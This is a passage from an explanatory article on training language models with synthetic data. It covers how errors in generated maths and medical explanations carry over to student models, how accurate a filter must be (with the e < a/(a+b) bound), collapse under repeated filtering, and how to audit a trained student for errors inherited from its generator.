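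Other results show limits to this tolerance. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports no significant overall difference between training on only correct solutions and training on a mix of correct and incorrect ones, but incorrect solutions hurt performance on easy tasks and improved it on hard ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), accuracy on school maths fell steadily from 43.61% to 13.80% as the share of corrupted training data rose from none to all. These solutions were corrupted deliberately, so they probably contain less sound reasoning than a model's ordinary failed attempts. Reinforcement learning then brought all the student models to about 60%, regardless of how much of their earlier data was corrupted, but it normally needs questions with known answers, which a new domain lacks.

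### Wrong facts are different

If a training example gives the wrong dose of a drug, it has no sound steps to make up for the error, and the student model can't work out the right dose by reasoning. The tolerance for errors found in maths therefore probably won't carry over to guidelines, statutes or product manuals.

Medical exam questions combine both kinds of content, because their explanations contain many facts that the final answer doesn't test. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on explanations that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for such questions. They filtered by the final answer, so 95.7% of the explanations came from attempts that reached the right answer. For the other 4.3%, they showed DeepSeek the answer and asked it to reason towards it.

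Training raised the student's accuracy from 72.9% to 76.3% with one attempt and from 74.7% to 84.1% with a vote over 64 attempts. But a judge model found a factual error in 50.3% of the steps in the student's explanations, up from 30.6% before training. Two clinical experts, who didn't know which model had written which step, found fewer errors but a similar increase, from about 23% to 36%. In one example, the student chose the right option but confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

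The student can't have copied most of these errors, because the judge flagged only 17.3% of the teacher's own steps. It seems to have learned to write like an expert without knowing enough to get the details right, like the students that learned to guess from unfamiliar facts. A weaker teacher caused a smaller rise, to 41.1%. Leaving out the explanations written to fit a known answer reduced the rise by about a quarter.

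A stricter answer filter wouldn't have solved the problem. On questions the student got right both before and after training, the share of steps with errors still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

### Turning mistakes into lessons

A developer can explain wrong answers instead of discarding them. In *QVAC Genesis III*, Vitabile, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter teacher model write multiple-choice questions from web pages and a 1.7-billion-parameter student model answer them. When the student was wrong or gave no clear answer, the teacher wrote a lesson that diagnosed the mistake and worked through the correct solution. When the student was right, the teacher explained why each option was right or wrong. This produced 191 billion tokens, 43% of them from questions the student failed.

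A new 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on this text did better than one trained on Cosmopedia-v2, an earlier synthetic dataset, with gains of up to 28.57% on a test of easy science questions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the corrective lessons, because the two datasets also differ in subject and style, and the baseline model was trained on its smaller dataset seven times over.

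*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning a model on ready-made corrections fails to teach it to correct itself, because the mistakes being corrected differ from the ones the model makes.

The larger problem in a specialised field is that the same teacher writes the question, the official answer and the lesson. The developers describe a format check on the questions, but no check of the official answers. If the teacher's official answer is the wrong dose and the student gives the right one, the procedure marks the student wrong and produces a persuasive lesson in favour of the wrong dose.

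### How good does a filter need to be?

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, give an exact answer for a simple case, in which a student learns yes/no labels from unlimited data. With the same symbols as before (e for the share of wrong labels, a and b for the shares of right and wrong examples that the filter passes), the kept data contains right and wrong labels in the ratio (1 − e)a to eb. The student learns the right answers if the right labels outnumber the wrong ones, which happens when:

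e < a / (a + b)

Without a filter, the student learns the opposite of the truth once more than half of the generator's examples are wrong. A filter that passes 95% of the right examples and 30% of the wrong ones raises this limit to 76%. If the filter makes the same errors as the generator and passes 80% of the wrong examples, the limit is only 54%.

If the generator mislabels every case of a certain kind, the error rate e is 1 for those cases, and no filter can make the right label more common. At best, a filter can remove them all, so the student sees no examples of that kind instead of mislabeled ones.

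To test the theory, Feng and colleagues trained a small model, the generator, to calculate eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its answers were within 1% of the correct values on only 20.2% of problems. They then used its answers to train new models. Without a filter, even 10 million answers produced a model worse than the generator, while a perfect filter nearly doubled the accuracy. A filter that kept every right answer had to reject roughly half of the wrong ones before the new model outperformed the generator.

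The generator couldn't have done this filtering itself. When it produced 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was right for 60.4% of problems, but its first choice was right for only 19.2%.

A stronger model isn't always a better filter. In a second test, Llama 2 learned to summarise news from an eighth of a dataset and then wrote summaries for all of it. Training a student on the summaries that Llama 2 gave the highest probability made it better than the generator. Selecting by Llama 3's probabilities worked about as well as choosing at random, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries. A model's probabilities partly reflect its own style, so Llama 3 might have done better if asked to judge the summaries' accuracy.

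The limit a / (a + b) predicted these results well, and a developer can estimate it before training. In the earlier example, where an expert read 100 kept and 100 discarded examples, the filter passed about 90% of the right examples and 35% of the wrong ones, which gives a limit of 72%.

### When filtering is repeated

If each student generates the data for the next, the filter's own errors matter more. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse a linear regression in which the filter accepts an example if it lies close enough to what the filter expects. After one round, the student's expected squared error has three parts:

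error = noise from the limited synthetic data + what remains of the first model's random error + (bias from the filter)²

More synthetic data shrinks the first part of the error. Filtering shrinks the second part, the first model's random error, but adds the third, the filter's own bias. A single round therefore helps when that bias is small compared with the random error.

Over many rounds, the student moves towards the outputs the filter is most likely to keep. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the filter is most likely to keep answers of 11, and the first student estimates 7. If each round closes half of the remaining gap to 11, the estimates run 7, 9, 10, 10.5, 10.75 and so on. The error falls from 3 to 0 in two rounds, then climbs back towards 1. A stricter filter closes the gap faster, but the estimates still approach 11.

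Yi and colleagues saw similar early gains in a model that generated images of handwritten digits. They trained it on only 500 real images, then retrained it 40 times on the 10% of its output that a filter rated most realistic. The model scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, close to the 17.56 of a model trained on 60,000 real images. However, they had trained the filter on those same 60,000 images. With filters trained on fewer images, progress stopped early or reversed. A developer in a new field usually lacks a filter trained on so much more of that field's data than the generator.

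Repeated selection can also reduce variety. Yi and colleagues describe earlier theoretical work in which always favouring the highest-reward answers leaves a model producing only such answers.

### Testing for inherited errors

A test can't reveal the generator's errors if the generator also wrote the test. Suppose a guideline gives one dose for children "under five", and the generator reads this as including five-year-olds. It will make the same mistake in the training examples and in the answer key. A student model that has learned the mistake will then score higher on that question than one that reads the guideline correctly. If the generator misunderstands 10% of the topics, a perfect copy of it scores 100% and a model that makes no mistakes scores 90%.

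Writing the test with a different model helps only where the two models' mistakes differ. Ugan and Waibel excluded synthetic speech from their tests and marked the English words in the test transcripts by hand. For a medical model, the equivalent would be real questions from clinicians, answered by experts who have read the original guidelines. None of these questions should appear in the training data or among the examples used to tune the filter.

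Evaluators should test the student before and after training, and should also test the untrained student with retrieval. Retrieval uses the original documents, so this comparison can help locate an error. If the untrained student with retrieval is right and the trained student is wrong, the fault is probably in the generated data or the training. If both make the same mistake, the document may be wrong or unclear.

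The generator should take the test too, under the conditions in which it wrote the data, for example with the guideline in view. The developer can then count how often each model gives the same wrong answer as the generator. Suppose there are 200 questions and the generator gets 30 of them wrong:

| Model | Right answers | Same wrong answer as the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 100 | 8 |
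| Student before training, with retrieval | 155 | 7 |
| Student after training | 150 | 20 |

Training has raised the student's accuracy from 50% to 75%, but the student now repeats 20 of the generator's 30 mistakes and probably inherited about 12 of those 20. Estimating how many it inherited requires knowing the number it shared before training, because models often choose the same wrong answer even when neither has learned from the other.

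For longer answers, the developer can count shared false claims instead. The audit by Jiang and colleagues is a good model. It compared answers to the same questions from the teacher and from the student before and after training, and the experts didn't know which model had given each answer. The developer can then read the shared mistakes to see whether they are scattered or come from a few misread passages, which can be corrected in the training data.
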